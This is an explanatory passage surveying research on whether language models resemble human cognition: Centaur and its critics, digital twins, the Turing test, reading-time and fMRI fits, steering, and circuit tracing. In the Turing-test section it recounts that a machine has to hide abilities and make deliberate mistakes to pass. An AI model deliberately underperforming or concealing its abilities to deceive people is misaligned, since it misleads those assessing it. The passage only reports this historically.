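Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90% of the volunteers in each experiment and tested it on the remaining 10%. Before each choice, the model received the text of the session so far, including the person's earlier choices. Its score was the average surprisal of the person's actual choices, this time in natural logarithms (−ln p). Lower is better, and guessing at random between two options scores 0.69.

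Centaur scored 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama without the extra training. A set of 14 specialist models from psychology and statistics, each designed for a particular kind of task, scored 0.56. These scores mean that Centaur typically assigned a probability of about 64% to the person's actual choice, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the specialist models. The improvement is modest but consistent, since Centaur beat the specialist models in all but one of the experiments for which the team had one.

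Psychologists normally fit a specialist model to each person separately, then predict that person's remaining choices, but Binz and colleagues fitted one set of parameters to everybody. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, point out that this puts the specialist models at a disadvantage. Centaur can pick up a person's habits from earlier in the session, so some of its lead may come from having more information about the individual.

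Binz and colleagues also tried experiments that were not in Psych-101:

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialist model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar experiments, new people | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Slot machines, three instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logic questions from a law school entrance test | 1.65 | 1.92 | None |

The new story was for the two-step task, which psychologists use to study planning. In the usual version, a volunteer picks one of two spaceships, each of which normally flies to a different planet, and looks for treasure there. Suppose a ship goes to the wrong planet for once and the volunteer finds treasure. A volunteer who repeats whatever worked last time will choose the same ship again, while one who plans will choose the other ship, because it normally goes to the planet with the treasure. Psych-101 contains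 the spaceship version, and the test replaced the spaceships with magic carpets.

Changing spaceships to carpets and adding a slot machine are both small changes. The specialist model did hardly better than chance with three machines (random guessing scores 1.10), but its parameters came from an experiment with two. The logic questions are a more demanding test because the team had kept all studies of logical reasoning out of Psych-101. Centaur again improved on Llama, although it typically assigned a probability of only about 19% to the answer a person actually gave. It also predicted behaviour well in six further kinds of experiment, including moral dilemmas and economic games.

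Centaur's uncertainty also predicted how long people took to choose. Under Hick's law, response time rises with the entropy of the choice, −Σ p ln p, which is 0.69 when two options are equally likely and 0.33 when one has a 90% chance. Using nearly four million response times, Binz and colleagues found that Centaur's entropies accounted for 87% of the variation, compared with 75% for Llama's and 77% for the specialist models'. These percentages include differences between people and experiments that the statistical method accounts for without the entropies, so the gaps between the percentages are more informative than their size.

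### Predicting a choice and producing a session

A model that predicts each choice well may still behave oddly when it makes its own choices. For example, a person playing two slot machines for 100 turns might choose machine 1 for the first 55, notice that it has stopped paying, and choose machine 2 for the rest. A model that ignores the winnings and always gives 95% probability to the person's previous choice is badly wrong once, at the switch, and right the other 98 times, so its average surprisal is only 0.08. But if the same model plays alone, it switches about five times at random, whether or not the machines are paying.

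Binz and colleagues knew of this problem and ran Centaur in three experiments with its own earlier choices as input. In the horizon task, where people decide how long to explore two slot machines before settling on one, Centaur earned an average of 54.1 points and people earned 52.8. In the two-step task, Centaur planned ahead in some runs, repeated earlier choices in others, and mixed the two in the rest, as people did. In the third experiment, people had to predict the moves of either a human or an artificial player in economic games. Centaur was right 64% of the time about humans and 35% about the artificial player, which people had also found harder to predict.

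Namazova and colleagues looked at different features of behaviour and found that Centaur matched people poorly. They had Centaur play a game with two machines that paid out 80% and 20% of the time, then swapped the odds after 50 turns. People and animals usually switch machines within several turns. Centaur switched only weakly, and in some runs it chose the same machine to the end. Plain Llama, which predicted individual choices less well, came closer to the expected pattern.

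The comparison data in that game came from a simple learning formula rather than from people, so it is weaker evidence about human likeness. After each turn, the formula moves a machine's estimated value V a fraction α of the way towards the reward r, by V ← V + α(r − V). With α = 0.5, a machine valued at 0.8 falls to 0.4 after one turn without a reward.

Namazova and colleagues used human data for the horizon task, which measures how people adjust their exploration to the number of choices they have left. People explore more when they have six free choices ahead of them than when they have one, because they have more chances to use what they learn. Centaur did not show this effect, and its share of good choices did not rise over the session as people's did. This is compatible with the earlier finding that Centaur earns about as many points as people, since two players can reach similar totals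 through different choices.

Centaur also took the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which is not in Psych-101. The player must work out from feedback whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number, and the rule changes without warning. People sometimes stick to the old rule or lose track of the new one. Centaur made both kinds of error far more often than people.

### Taking away the task

Centaur may predict people's choices well but simulate them poorly because it relies heavily on patterns in the sequence of earlier choices. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu separated the choice history from the description of the task. Centaur beat the specialist models even when it was given no task at all, but it did worse than them in other experiments that removed the history.

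Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, took the four tasks that Centaur had predicted best and altered the text in three ways. In one version they deleted the instructions and kept the record of what happened on each turn. In another they deleted everything except the choices, leaving a bare string of key presses. In the last they replaced the instructions with an order to output the letter J every time, whatever else the text contained. (Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, an article about the experiment, gives the order as "Please choose option A".)

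Even when told to answer J, Centaur kept predicting the keys the volunteers had actually pressed, and it beat the specialist models on all four tasks. It also beat them on all four without instructions, and on two of the four when given only the key presses. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

The J test does not fully support that conclusion. The text Liu and Ding gave Centaur still included the record of a volunteer who had plainly been ignoring the order to press J. A psychologist asked to predict that volunteer's next key press would also disregard the order, and Centaur's training had rewarded it only for predicting what volunteers did. Removing the instructions is also a weak test when a reader could work out the game from the remaining text, which mentions trees, gardens and the points for planting them.

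The test with only key presses is better evidence. It gave Centaur no task to understand, so Centaur must have been using regularities such as people's tendency to repeat or alternate. Those regularities are real features of human behaviour. Centaur also uses the description of the task, since its predictions were significantly better with the original text than with any altered version. But a specialist model that predicts people's choices less well than Centaur does from key presses alone is a poor standard, so Centaur's lead over such models is less impressive than it first looked.

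Ding describes the problem to Live Science as overfitting, like a student who learns tricks for an exam. In the ordinary sense, an overfitted model fails on new data, but Centaur did well on new people and on several new experiments. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute told Live Science that the wider research programme "is not refuted", because Liu and Ding tried only four tasks. He added that they had shifted the burden of proof.

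Binz's team had not answered Live Science's questions about the criticism before it published its article. When *Nature* published the original paper, Binz told Whalen in *Groundbreaking new AI trained on psychology studies can predict human behavior* that Centaur "needs to be externally validated by the research community". The team planned to quadruple the training data and include people from more countries.

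### Remembering 256 digits

The plainest failures of human likeness are cases where Centaur does too well. According to *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025), a news article by Cathleen O'Grady for *Science*, the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues gave it a test of short-term memory. It could recall up to 256 digits, while people commonly manage about seven. They could also prompt it to respond in a reaction time of one millisecond, which is far too fast for human nerves and muscles. (Centaur works only with text, so this was presumably a time it wrote down, and not the speed of the computer.)

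Psych-101 includes digit span experiments, so Centaur's training data contained examples of people forgetting. People forget digits because they have to hold them in mind, whereas a language model can use its whole input each time it writes a word, and Centaur's training texts were up to 32,768 tokens long. Centaur had learned how often people fail only on lists of the lengths psychologists normally use. With a much longer list, it had no human failures to imitate and nothing in its design to make it forget.

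Bowers and colleagues generalize from this in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, arguing that the model lacks the most basic constraints on human thought, so simple changes to an experiment or absurd instructions make it behave in wildly implausible ways. They add that the *Nature* paper included no severe tests of Centaur, meaning tests of the particular effects that psychologists use to decide between theories.

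A good score on held-out volunteers is therefore evidence of how the model will do in experiments similar to those in its training data, but it is little evidence of what the model will do when someone changes a condition that none of those experiments varied. The digit test shows that a developer can train a model to imitate people closely on many tasks without giving it a human memory limit.

### The same choices by another process

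Bowers also told O'Grady that Centaur's inner workings are nothing like a person's. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) make this objection at length in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*. They call inferring human-like mechanisms from human-level results the "ascription fallacy". Centaur was trained to match human choices, so one would expect it to match them whatever its inner workings.

They tested this on the two-step task. They gave other language models, which had no training on the task, a description of its structure and measured how well the models fitted people's choices. The fit was close to Centaur's, and in some comparisons the difference was not statistically significant. If several systems fit the choices about equally well, the fit doesn't show which of them, if any, works as people do. Binz and colleagues had also reported that the extra training improved Centaur's match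 to brain scans, but Da Pelo and colleagues obtained similar matches from models without that training.

A model that copied people in every respect would have to be a person. Da Pelo and colleagues quote Arturo Rosenblueth and Norbert Wiener's remark that the best model of a cat is another cat, or preferably the same one. Instead of requiring a complete match, they propose rating systems on three scales: how far the design copies the structure of the original, how wide a range of tasks it covers, and how closely its performance matches. Centaur does well on range and performance but poorly on structure.

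*Not Even Wrong* (2025) goes further and describes Centaur as a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. It argues that the same method would probably fit any data with some statistical regularity, including data that people did not produce. If so, success with human data shows that human choices have regularities, which matters for Landgrebe and Smith's argument, but it shows little about what kind of mind made those choices.

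However, a model that doesn't explain people's choices can still help researchers find an explanation. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. Binz and colleagues asked another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to explain the choices. Its explanation was that people count the positive ratings and follow the most reliable expert only to break a tie. The team turned this into a formula and compared it with Centaur using AIC, a measure of misfit that also penalizes extra parameters, so lower scores are better. The formula scored 181.7 and Centaur 72.5, which meant the formula missed something predictable in the choices.

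They then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted and the formula did not. In all of them, people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. So the team replaced the tie-break with a weighted average of two ways of scoring:

- **Equal weights:** every positive rating counts as 1.
- **Reliable experts first:** positive ratings count as 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, in order of the experts' reliability.

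Suppose the best expert likes product A, and the second and third like product B. With equal weights, B wins by 2 to 1. With the other weights, A wins by 1 to 0.75. If a person gives the other weights a share σ and equal weights the rest, B scores 2 − 1.25σ and A scores 1, so A wins when σ is above 0.8. Centaur was used only to show how much there was to explain. The new formula matched Centaur, at 71.7, and anyone can read it. It is a hypothesis about how people choose, which psychologists could test with response times or by asking people to think aloud.

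### Imitating one person

Psych-101 contains almost no information about who the volunteers were, so Centaur is mainly a model of people in general. Copying a particular person is harder. In 2025, Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues tested "digital twins" in 19 studies. Each twin was a language model that was given one American's answers to several hundred survey questions and asked to answer new questions as that person. The researchers then compared the twin's answers with the person's own.

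The twins' answers were about 75% accurate, but their correlation with the originals' answers averaged only about 0.2, which means the twins accounted for about 4% of the variation between people. Accuracy can be high even when a model doesn't distinguish between people. If everyone answers 3, 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, a model that always answers 4 is never more than one point out. Models given only a person's demographic details were just as accurate as the twins, although the detailed answers improved the correlation.

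The twins also differed from one another less than the real people did. A language model tends to give the most typical answer for someone of a given description, but real people often give less typical ones. A group of twins might therefore estimate average opinion reasonably well but miss most of the disagreement.

In *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?*, Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to test whether a model can reproduce the way a particular person thinks. They collected 3,422 first-author papers by 217 AI researchers and extracted the background, motivation, approach and solution from each introduction. They then gave a model a researcher's papers on earlier topics and asked it to work out how that researcher would tackle a problem from their newest topic. The change of topic was meant to stop the model from reusing the researcher's old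 methods.

Another language model, GPT-5-nano, rated the results from 1 to 5 on features such as how the researcher frames a problem and which trade-offs they prefer. For the framing of problems, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored:

| What GPT-5.1 received | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the researcher | 4.16 |
| Papers by other researchers | 4.08 |
| The researcher's papers on earlier topics | 4.26 |
| The researcher's other papers on the new topic | 4.51 |
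| The researcher's actual reasoning for the test paper | 4.64 |

Giving the model a researcher's earlier work raised the score by only 0.10 over giving it nothing. Papers on the new topic helped more, which suggests that the model picked up more of the field's methods than of the researcher's habits. The model also scored high with no information, so much of the rating measured ordinary competent research.

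Three senior PhD students then judged 100 outputs from each set-up. When GPT-5.1 had only the earlier papers, they classed 51% of its outputs as simple imitation of past research and 38% as failed attempts at something deeper. They judged that 2% successfully transferred the person's way of thinking, which rose to 4% with papers on the new topic.

Gu and colleagues also trained one model on all the researchers together. Its wording moved closer to the researchers' wording, but its scores for framing and logic fell. Gu's team suggests that averaging over many people erases what is distinctive about each.

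These results are weaker evidence about thinking than the title suggests. An introduction is a polished account that co-authors and reviewers helped shape, and the researcher may have developed the idea in a different order. The students agreed with one another only moderately. It would also help to know how often a close colleague could predict a researcher's approach to a new topic. If colleagues rarely succeed either, the 2% may reflect the difficulty of the task more than the model's ability. GPT-5.1 is no longer among the strongest models, but a stronger one would have just as little information about the person.

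### The Turing test

Passing the Turing test requires much less than copying a particular person, since the machine can pretend to be anyone. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego ran the test in its original three-party form. Each judge chatted with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was the person. The judges were students and paid online participants.

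OpenAI's GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test when instructed to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Judges picked it as the human 73% of the time. With the same instructions, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was picked 56% of the time. Without the character, the figures fell to 36% for GPT-4.5 and 38% for Llama. ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turns the user's statements into questions, was picked 23% of the time, and GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model also given no character, was picked 21% of the time.

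The character accounted for most of the difference in results, although GPT-4.5 had the same parameters and knowledge with or without it. So the test largely measured how the model presented itself. Judges mostly made small talk, which is a sensible way to look for a person but reveals little about how either party reasons. Longer conversations or judges more experienced with chatbots might have produced a different result.

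If a machine were indistinguishable from a person, judges would have to guess, and they would choose it as the human half the time. They chose GPT-4.5 with its character 73% of the time, so it fitted their idea of a human better than the actual humans did. To pass, a machine also has to hide some of its abilities, because instant and correct answers to hard questions would give it away. In the 1950 paper that introduced the test, Alan Turing wrote that a judge could unmask a machine by its accuracy at arithmetic, and that the machine should make mistakes on purpose.

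## Comparisons with reading times and brain recordings

Psychologists can take measurements while a person is thinking, as well as recording their final choices and answers. They can time how long a reader spends on each word, or scan the brain of someone listening to a story. These measurements provide more information about the thinking process, because two readers who understand a sentence equally well may slow down at different words.

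Reading times and brain recordings also let researchers test whether models become less human-like as they become more capable. Researchers take a family of models that differ mainly in size and check which one best predicts people's reading times or brain activity. Smaller models predict better in some comparisons and larger ones in others, depending on which measurements researchers take from the model and what they control for.

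### Predicting how long people spend on a word

Surprisal is the penalty used in training, −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to a word. It is 1 bit when p is 1/2 and 3 bits when p is 1/8. In the 2000s, the linguists John Hale and Roger Levy developed a theory that readers constantly anticipate what comes next, and that a word takes more effort to read the higher its surprisal. If each bit added 4 milliseconds, a reader would spend 8 milliseconds longer on the 3-bit word than on the 1-bit word, other things being equal.

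Other things rarely are equal, since long words take longer to read whatever their surprisal. Researchers therefore fit two equations to the recorded times. The baseline uses only simple features, such as a word's length and its position in the sentence. The second equation adds surprisal:

time = a + b × length + c × position + d × surprisal

Software chooses the values of a, b, c and d that fit the recorded times most closely. The language model's score, ΔLL, is the increase in log-likelihood over the baseline when the equation includes surprisal. A ΔLL of 3 means that including surprisal makes the recorded data about 20 times as probable.

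In *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, Oh and Schuler (2022) scored 17 models from three families in this way. The models ranged from 124 million to 66 billion parameters. One set of reading times came from 181 people who read ten stories one word at a time, pressing a button for the next. The other came from the eye movements of ten people reading 67 newspaper editorials.

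In all three families, the larger the model, the better it predicted the text and the worse it predicted reading times. Earlier studies, mostly of smaller and older kinds of network, had found that models that predicted text better also predicted reading times better. So models seem to become more like human readers as they get better at predicting text, up to a point, and then less like them.

### Names, nouns and rare words

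The fit gets worse because surprisal falls much further for some words than for others. If a large model's surprisals were all exactly half those of a small model, the software would double d and the fit would be the same.

Oh and Schuler found that people spent longer on nouns, adjectives and names than the equation predicted, and that the gap was wider for larger models. The equation compensated by predicting times that were too long for function words, such as conjunctions.

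Suppose an editorial gives the full name of an obscure government minister. After the first name, a small model might assign the surname a probability of 1/64, which is a surprisal of 6 bits. A large model whose training data mentioned the minister often might assign it 1/2, or 1 bit. Most readers have never heard of the minister, so they slow down at the surname, as the small model's higher surprisal predicts.

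Oh and Schuler concluded that large models memorize sequences from far more text than anyone could read. In 2024, Oh, Shisen Yue and Schuler traced the effect to word frequency. According to Lin and Schuler's summary of that work in *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025), larger models with more training data predict rare words better, so their surprisal for those words no longer matches how hard readers find them.

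The amount of training seems to matter more than the size of the network. Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, varied the two separately and found that most models of a modern size fit reading times best after about two billion tokens of training. With more training, their predictions moved away from people's. By comparison, a 20-year-old has taken in between 30 million and 400 million words, according to an estimate cited in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026). Models therefore fit reading times best after training on more language than a person gets, perhaps because they learn less from each word.

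Some reading behavior is hard to predict from surprisal, whatever the model's size. In "The horse raced past the barn fell", most people take "raced" as the main verb and have to start again at "fell". Oh and Schuler cite experiments in which people slowed down far more on sentences like this than surprisal predicted. They also cite work in which models with limited access to earlier text predicted reading times better than models that could use all of it. This is consistent with the finding that Centaur remembers digits better than people do.

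### The same test with brain scans

Lin and Schuler repeated the comparison with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. These changes lag the activity by several seconds, so they spread each word's surprisal over the seconds that followed it. They used the same three families of models and two sets of scans, one from 78 people listening to stories and a smaller one from people reading short passages.

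Surprisal from larger models fit both sets of scans worse. The trend was less regular than for reading times, which Lin and Schuler attribute to noise in the scans. When they averaged the data across participants and repeated the analysis, the trend remained significant for the stories but not for the passages. The brain-scan evidence therefore supports the same conclusion as the reading times, but less strongly. Lin and Schuler expect newer and larger models to fit worse still, but did not test any.

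### Predictions from the inner layers

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and surprisal is usually calculated from the last one. Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, argue that researchers underestimated large models by looking only at that layer. They used the logit lens, which feeds the numbers from an inner layer into the model's output step, skipping the layers in between. This shows roughly what the model would predict if it stopped at the inner layer.

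They applied the lens to 21 models with between 14 million and 66 billion parameters. The best-fitting layer was usually not the last, and inner layers of the larger models fit human data as well as small models did, or better. The best depth depended on what people were doing:

| Human measure | ΔLL, first fifth of layers | ΔLL, middle fifth | ΔLL, last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time looking at each word of an editorial | 16.5 | 17.4 | 10.4 |
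| Time before pressing the button for the next word of a story | 23.6 | 21.2 | 7.1 |
| Time to choose the next word of a story from two options | 1.6 | 8.2 | 31.8 |

A reader's eyes usually move on from a word after about 200 milliseconds, but choosing between two words takes longer and requires understanding the sentence so far. Kuribayashi and colleagues suggest that a language model's early layers correspond to fast, shallow stages of reading and its later layers to slower, fuller ones.

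The pattern is suggestive, but it depends partly on the tool used to read the layers. Kuribayashi's team also tested the N400, an electrical response in the brain that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word. On one N400 dataset, the logit lens gave a ΔLL of 57.5 for the first fifth of layers and 32.3 for the last. A refinement called the tuned lens, which the team applied to 14 of the models, gave 11.3 and 37.1, so the last layers fit better than the first. Large models also have more layers to choose from, up to 64 in this experiment compared with 6 in the smallest model. If fits vary partly by luck, the best of 64 layers will tend to beat the best of 6, so a fair comparison of model sizes has to allow for the difference in layer count.

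Still, the result is compatible with Oh and Schuler's. A large model could form a rough prediction in its inner layers, much like a reader's, and then refine it with knowledge that readers lack, making it more accurate but less human. If so, a system could become more capable by adding to human-like processing rather than replacing it. But a good fit to reading times shows only that the early prediction resembles a reader's expectations, and the model may have computed it quite differently.

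### How researchers compute a brain score

Surprisal is a single number per word. A layer also computes a vector for each word, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that the rest of the model uses. A brain score measures how well these vectors predict brain activity. Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier (2024), in *fMRI predictors based on language models of increasing complexity*, computed one from scans of 49 English speakers listening to *The Little Prince* in nine runs of about ten minutes. They averaged the listeners into a single brain and then followed these steps:

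1. Give the model the text of the book and record a layer's vector for each word.
2. Spread the vectors over time to imitate the delayed blood response, and line them up with the scans.
3. For each voxel (a small cube of brain), find weights β₁ to βₙ so that the sum β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₙxₙ comes close to the recorded activity, where x₁ to xₙ are the numbers in the vector. Use only eight of the nine runs, and penalize large weights.
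4. Use these weights to predict the voxel's activity in the ninth run, and correlate the prediction with the recording.
5. Repeat until every run has served as the test, average the correlations, and keep the best layer for that voxel.

Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier did this for 28 models with 124 million to 14.2 billion parameters. The score rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the parameter count (r = 0.95), so each doubling in size added about the same amount. Among the ten models with more than 3 billion parameters, size no longer predicted the score significantly, but models that did better on language tests still tended to be more like the brain on this measure.

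They also found that the smallest models predicted both halves of the brain about equally well, while the largest predicted the left half better. The left half is dominant for language in about 90% of healthy people, so this is a sign that the larger models' vectors contain something relevant to language.

### Why a high score is weak evidence of a shared mechanism

In 2021, Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 models with three sets of brain recordings. The best model, GPT2-XL, accounted for 100% of the variation left in one set after allowing for noise. The researchers took this as evidence that the brain may also be optimized to predict the next word. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, reanalysed the same recordings and found much simpler explanations for most of the match.

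In the main dataset, people read passages of three or four sentences while a scanner recorded their response to each sentence. Earlier studies shuffled the sentences before splitting them into training and test data, so both sets often contained sentences from the same passage. This was a problem because brain signals drift slowly, which makes scans taken close together look alike. Feghhi and colleagues built a predictor that used only which scans were close together in time, with no information about language, and it beat GPT2-XL on the shuffled data. When they stopped splitting passages between the training and test data, GPT2-XL's middle layers went from making the worst predictions to making the best.

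They then asked how much of the remaining match simple features could explain. For the main dataset's two experiments, the shares were:

| Features | Share of GPT2-XL's match, first experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position in the passage | 39% | 61% |
| Also a fixed vector for each word, whatever its context | 81% | 90% |
| Also word senses and sentence structure | 90% | 98% |

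For example, a brain region may be more active when a sentence is longer. The model's vectors also contain information about sentence length, so the regression can use it to predict the activity and the score will rise, but a word count would have worked as well. Length and position also explained almost all of the match for an untrained GPT2-XL with random parameters. Schrimpf's team had been surprised that untrained models did well, and the result had led to speculation that the design of these networks is itself brain-like.

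The match was also small in absolute terms. With whole passages, GPT2-XL reduced the squared prediction error by 3% to 4%, compared with always guessing the average. Much of the remaining error is noise that no model could predict.

Feghhi and colleagues showed that researchers cannot use the score to tell whether brains and language models work alike until they rule out mundane explanations for it. They did not show that the two work differently, and they did not test datasets with many hours of scans per person, where they think complex features may have a larger advantage over simple ones. Da Pelo and colleagues raise a similar problem with Centaur's match to brain scans. Many of the brain regions involved deal with vision, movement or other broad demands of the task, so a model could predict their activity from the kind of task alone.

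Most of these comparisons also concern the brain's language regions. Xie and Alanwar point out that people with severe aphasia, who have lost much of their language, can still do arithmetic and algebra and reason about other people's minds. So even a perfect match in the language regions would provide little evidence about whether a model reasons as people do.

### Controlling for the size of the vectors

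Larger models usually have longer vectors, which give the regression more numbers to predict from. In one dataset used in *Vectors from Larger Language Models Predict Human Reading Time and fMRI Data* (Lin, Zhu and Schuler, 2025), the regression was fitted to only about 308 sentences per person, while the vectors held up to 9,216 numbers. Testing on new sentences guards against memorizing the data, but a large random network still mixes information about recent words in thousands of ways, and some of those mixtures will happen to follow brain activity. Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier saw a version of this when they gave each word a fixed random vector and found that vectors with 1,024 numbers predicted the scans better than vectors with 300.

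Lin and colleagues repeated the standard comparison with 25 models and found that larger models predicted reading times or brain activity better on three of five datasets. They then compared trained models from another family, Pythia, with untrained copies of the same size. Larger untrained copies also predicted better on most of the datasets, so the researchers subtracted each untrained copy's score from the trained model's score to find what training had added.

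For example, suppose a small model scores 0.10 before training and 0.16 after, while a large one scores 0.19 and 0.20. The large model scores higher, but training added 0.06 to the small model's score and only 0.01 to the large one's. Lin and colleagues found this pattern in their data. The gain from training shrank with model size in all 20 combinations of dataset and layer, significantly in 14 of them, and on three of the five datasets it fell to zero at a few billion parameters.

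Such a result could also arise if large models were already close to the best score that noisy data allow, so that training could add little. Lin and colleagues checked this on two datasets and found nearly all the scores below that limit. They also cite Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues, who selected the same number of units from every model and found no trend with size. The rise in raw brain scores is therefore poor evidence that larger models are more like the brain, although neither control explains why Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier's larger models favoured the left hemisphere.

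The choices that reverse the result are easier to see side by side:

| Researchers | What they took from the model | Human data | Fit as models get larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oh and Schuler | Surprisal, last layer | Reading times | Worse |
| Lin and Schuler | Surprisal, last layer | fMRI | Worse |
| Kuribayashi and colleagues | Surprisal, inner layers | Reading times, N400 | As good or better |
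| Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier | Vectors, best layer | fMRI | Better |
| Lin and colleagues | Vectors, minus an untrained copy | Reading times, fMRI | Worse |

Surprisal from the last layer tests whether a model predicts the words that readers expect. A looser test, using the model's vectors, is whether a regression can recover brain activity from the information they contain. A model can do well on the vector test but badly on the surprisal test if it contains more information than a reader has. Since capability depends on the final prediction, the surprisal results are better evidence that models' predictions eventually diverge from human expectations as the models get better at predicting text.

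Studies that follow one model through training suggest that its likeness to humans and its ability rise together at first. Xie and Alanwar describe a study in which the match to the brain peaked after 2 to 8 billion tokens and then levelled off or fell, although training continued to 300 billion. This peak is close to the two billion tokens that Oh and Schuler found best for matching reading times. The match to the brain followed the model's grasp of grammar and other formal patterns more closely than its ability to use language for a purpose.

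Other work links brain likeness to ability more closely. *fMRI-LM* (2025) cites Shen's finding that a model's match to the brain correlates strongly with its performance and improves before its abilities do. *Do Large Language Models Think Like the Brain?* (2025), which covers 14 models, found that instruction tuning improved both the match and performance. But Kuribayashi and colleagues note that instruction tuning has had opposite effects on how well models match brain data and how well they match reading behaviour. The correlation also doesn't show whether being brain-like helps a model or whether good training produces both brain likeness and ability.

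### Steering a model with brain data

Intervening on a model tests more directly whether likeness helps. In steering, researchers add a fixed vector v, scaled by a strength α, to a layer's vector h while the model runs, so that h becomes h + αv. The model's parameters stay the same.

Mingqing Xiao, Kai Du and Zhouchen Lin used brain scans to steer language models in *Beyond representational alignment with brain-guided language models for robust reasoning*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026. According to Xie and Alanwar, the three researchers steered ten models, with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters, along directions shared between the models' vectors and scans of people doing tasks. Accuracy on reasoning problems rose by up to 13 percentage points. The gains were distinct from those from supervision with language alone, which suggests that the scans contributed something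 useful.

Improvements of that size are also possible without brain data. In *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2025), steering raised a small Llama model's accuracy on logical arguments from 58% to 74%. The aim was to make the model less likely to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of whether it follows. People have the same bias, so the model improved by becoming less human-like in one respect. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) reports a larger gain, from 27% to 55% on a number puzzle, after researchers strengthened a single feature associated with surprise in conversation.

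Steering can also make a model less accurate. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026), researchers strengthened three features that seemed related to reasoning. Accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems stayed at 27% with one feature and fell to 20% and 10% with the other two. The researchers warn that a change in accuracy does not reliably show that a feature is related to reasoning, because adding certain words to a model's text can raise scores on the same tests.

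The 13-point gain shows that brain scans can help researchers find a useful direction, but not that the steered models reasoned more like people. To attribute the gain to greater similarity to people, researchers would have to show that brain-derived directions produce larger gains than equally strong steering in random directions and in directions derived from scrambled scans. The steered models should also become more humanlike in other ways, such as finding the same problems hard or making the same mistakes. Because 13 points is the largest gain, it is not a reliable guide to what a typical model would gain.

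Using brain recordings also risks circularity, because a reader's brain activity reflects the text, and the recordings may only give the model statistics it could have got from the words. *Brain-Grounded Axes for Reading and Steering LLM States* (2025) tests this with a brain-derived direction related to how common words are. Steering a model along this direction changed the frequency of its words as intended, while a direction derived from text alone changed it the opposite way and made the model worse at predicting text. The two directions were therefore different, but the supporting evidence from fMRI was weak. The average correlation was 0.089, compared with 0.072 by chance, and results varied from person to person.

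Brain recordings can also serve as extra training data. Xie and Alanwar cite work by Omer Moussa and colleagues, who fine-tuned speech models on brain scans of people listening to stories and improved the models' handling of meaning and their performance on other tasks. The models had learned mainly from sound, and the scans contained information about what the words meant to the listeners. A model could benefit from that information without processing it as a brain does.

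## The steps models compute and the steps they report

A correlation between a model's vectors and brain activity does not show how the model uses those vectors. Researchers can learn more by tracing one computation through the layers, changing an intermediate result and checking whether the answer changes as expected. They can then compare the computation with the model's own explanation of it.

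### Tracing a computation

Single neurons in a language model are hard to interpret because most of them take part in many unrelated tasks. In a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that the AI company Anthropic released in 2024, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, got around this by training a substitute network with 30 million "features". Only a few features are active at a time, and many have a recognizable subject, such as Texas. The team then worked in four steps:

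1. Run a prompt through the substitute network and record which features are active.
2. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer.
3. Drop the weak connections and group related features by hand. The result is an attribution graph, a diagram of the route from prompt to answer.
4. Return to the original model, suppress or add a group of features, and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

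For example, the model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California ones, the answer changed to Sacramento. The model therefore worked out the state first, although it also used a shortcut.

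Some of the graphs show steps that resemble what people do. When the model wrote a rhyming couplet, features for the word "rabbit" were active before it began the line that ended in "rabbit". The team found this kind of planning in about half the poems they examined.

The fourth step is needed because the substitute network copies the original imperfectly. It also takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it cannot explain why the model moves information from one word to another. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying graph for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published came from these successes, so the examples show that a model can work in a certain way, but not how often it does.

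### Adding 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two paths at once. One path is approximate and goes from "something near 36" and "something near 60" to "a sum near 92". The other uses only the last digits and goes from 6 and 9 to "a sum ending in 5". Together, the two results give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

The approximate path can be imprecise. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so any estimate between 90 and 100 is enough to identify 95. The graph contains no step where the model carries a 1 from the ones column to the tens.

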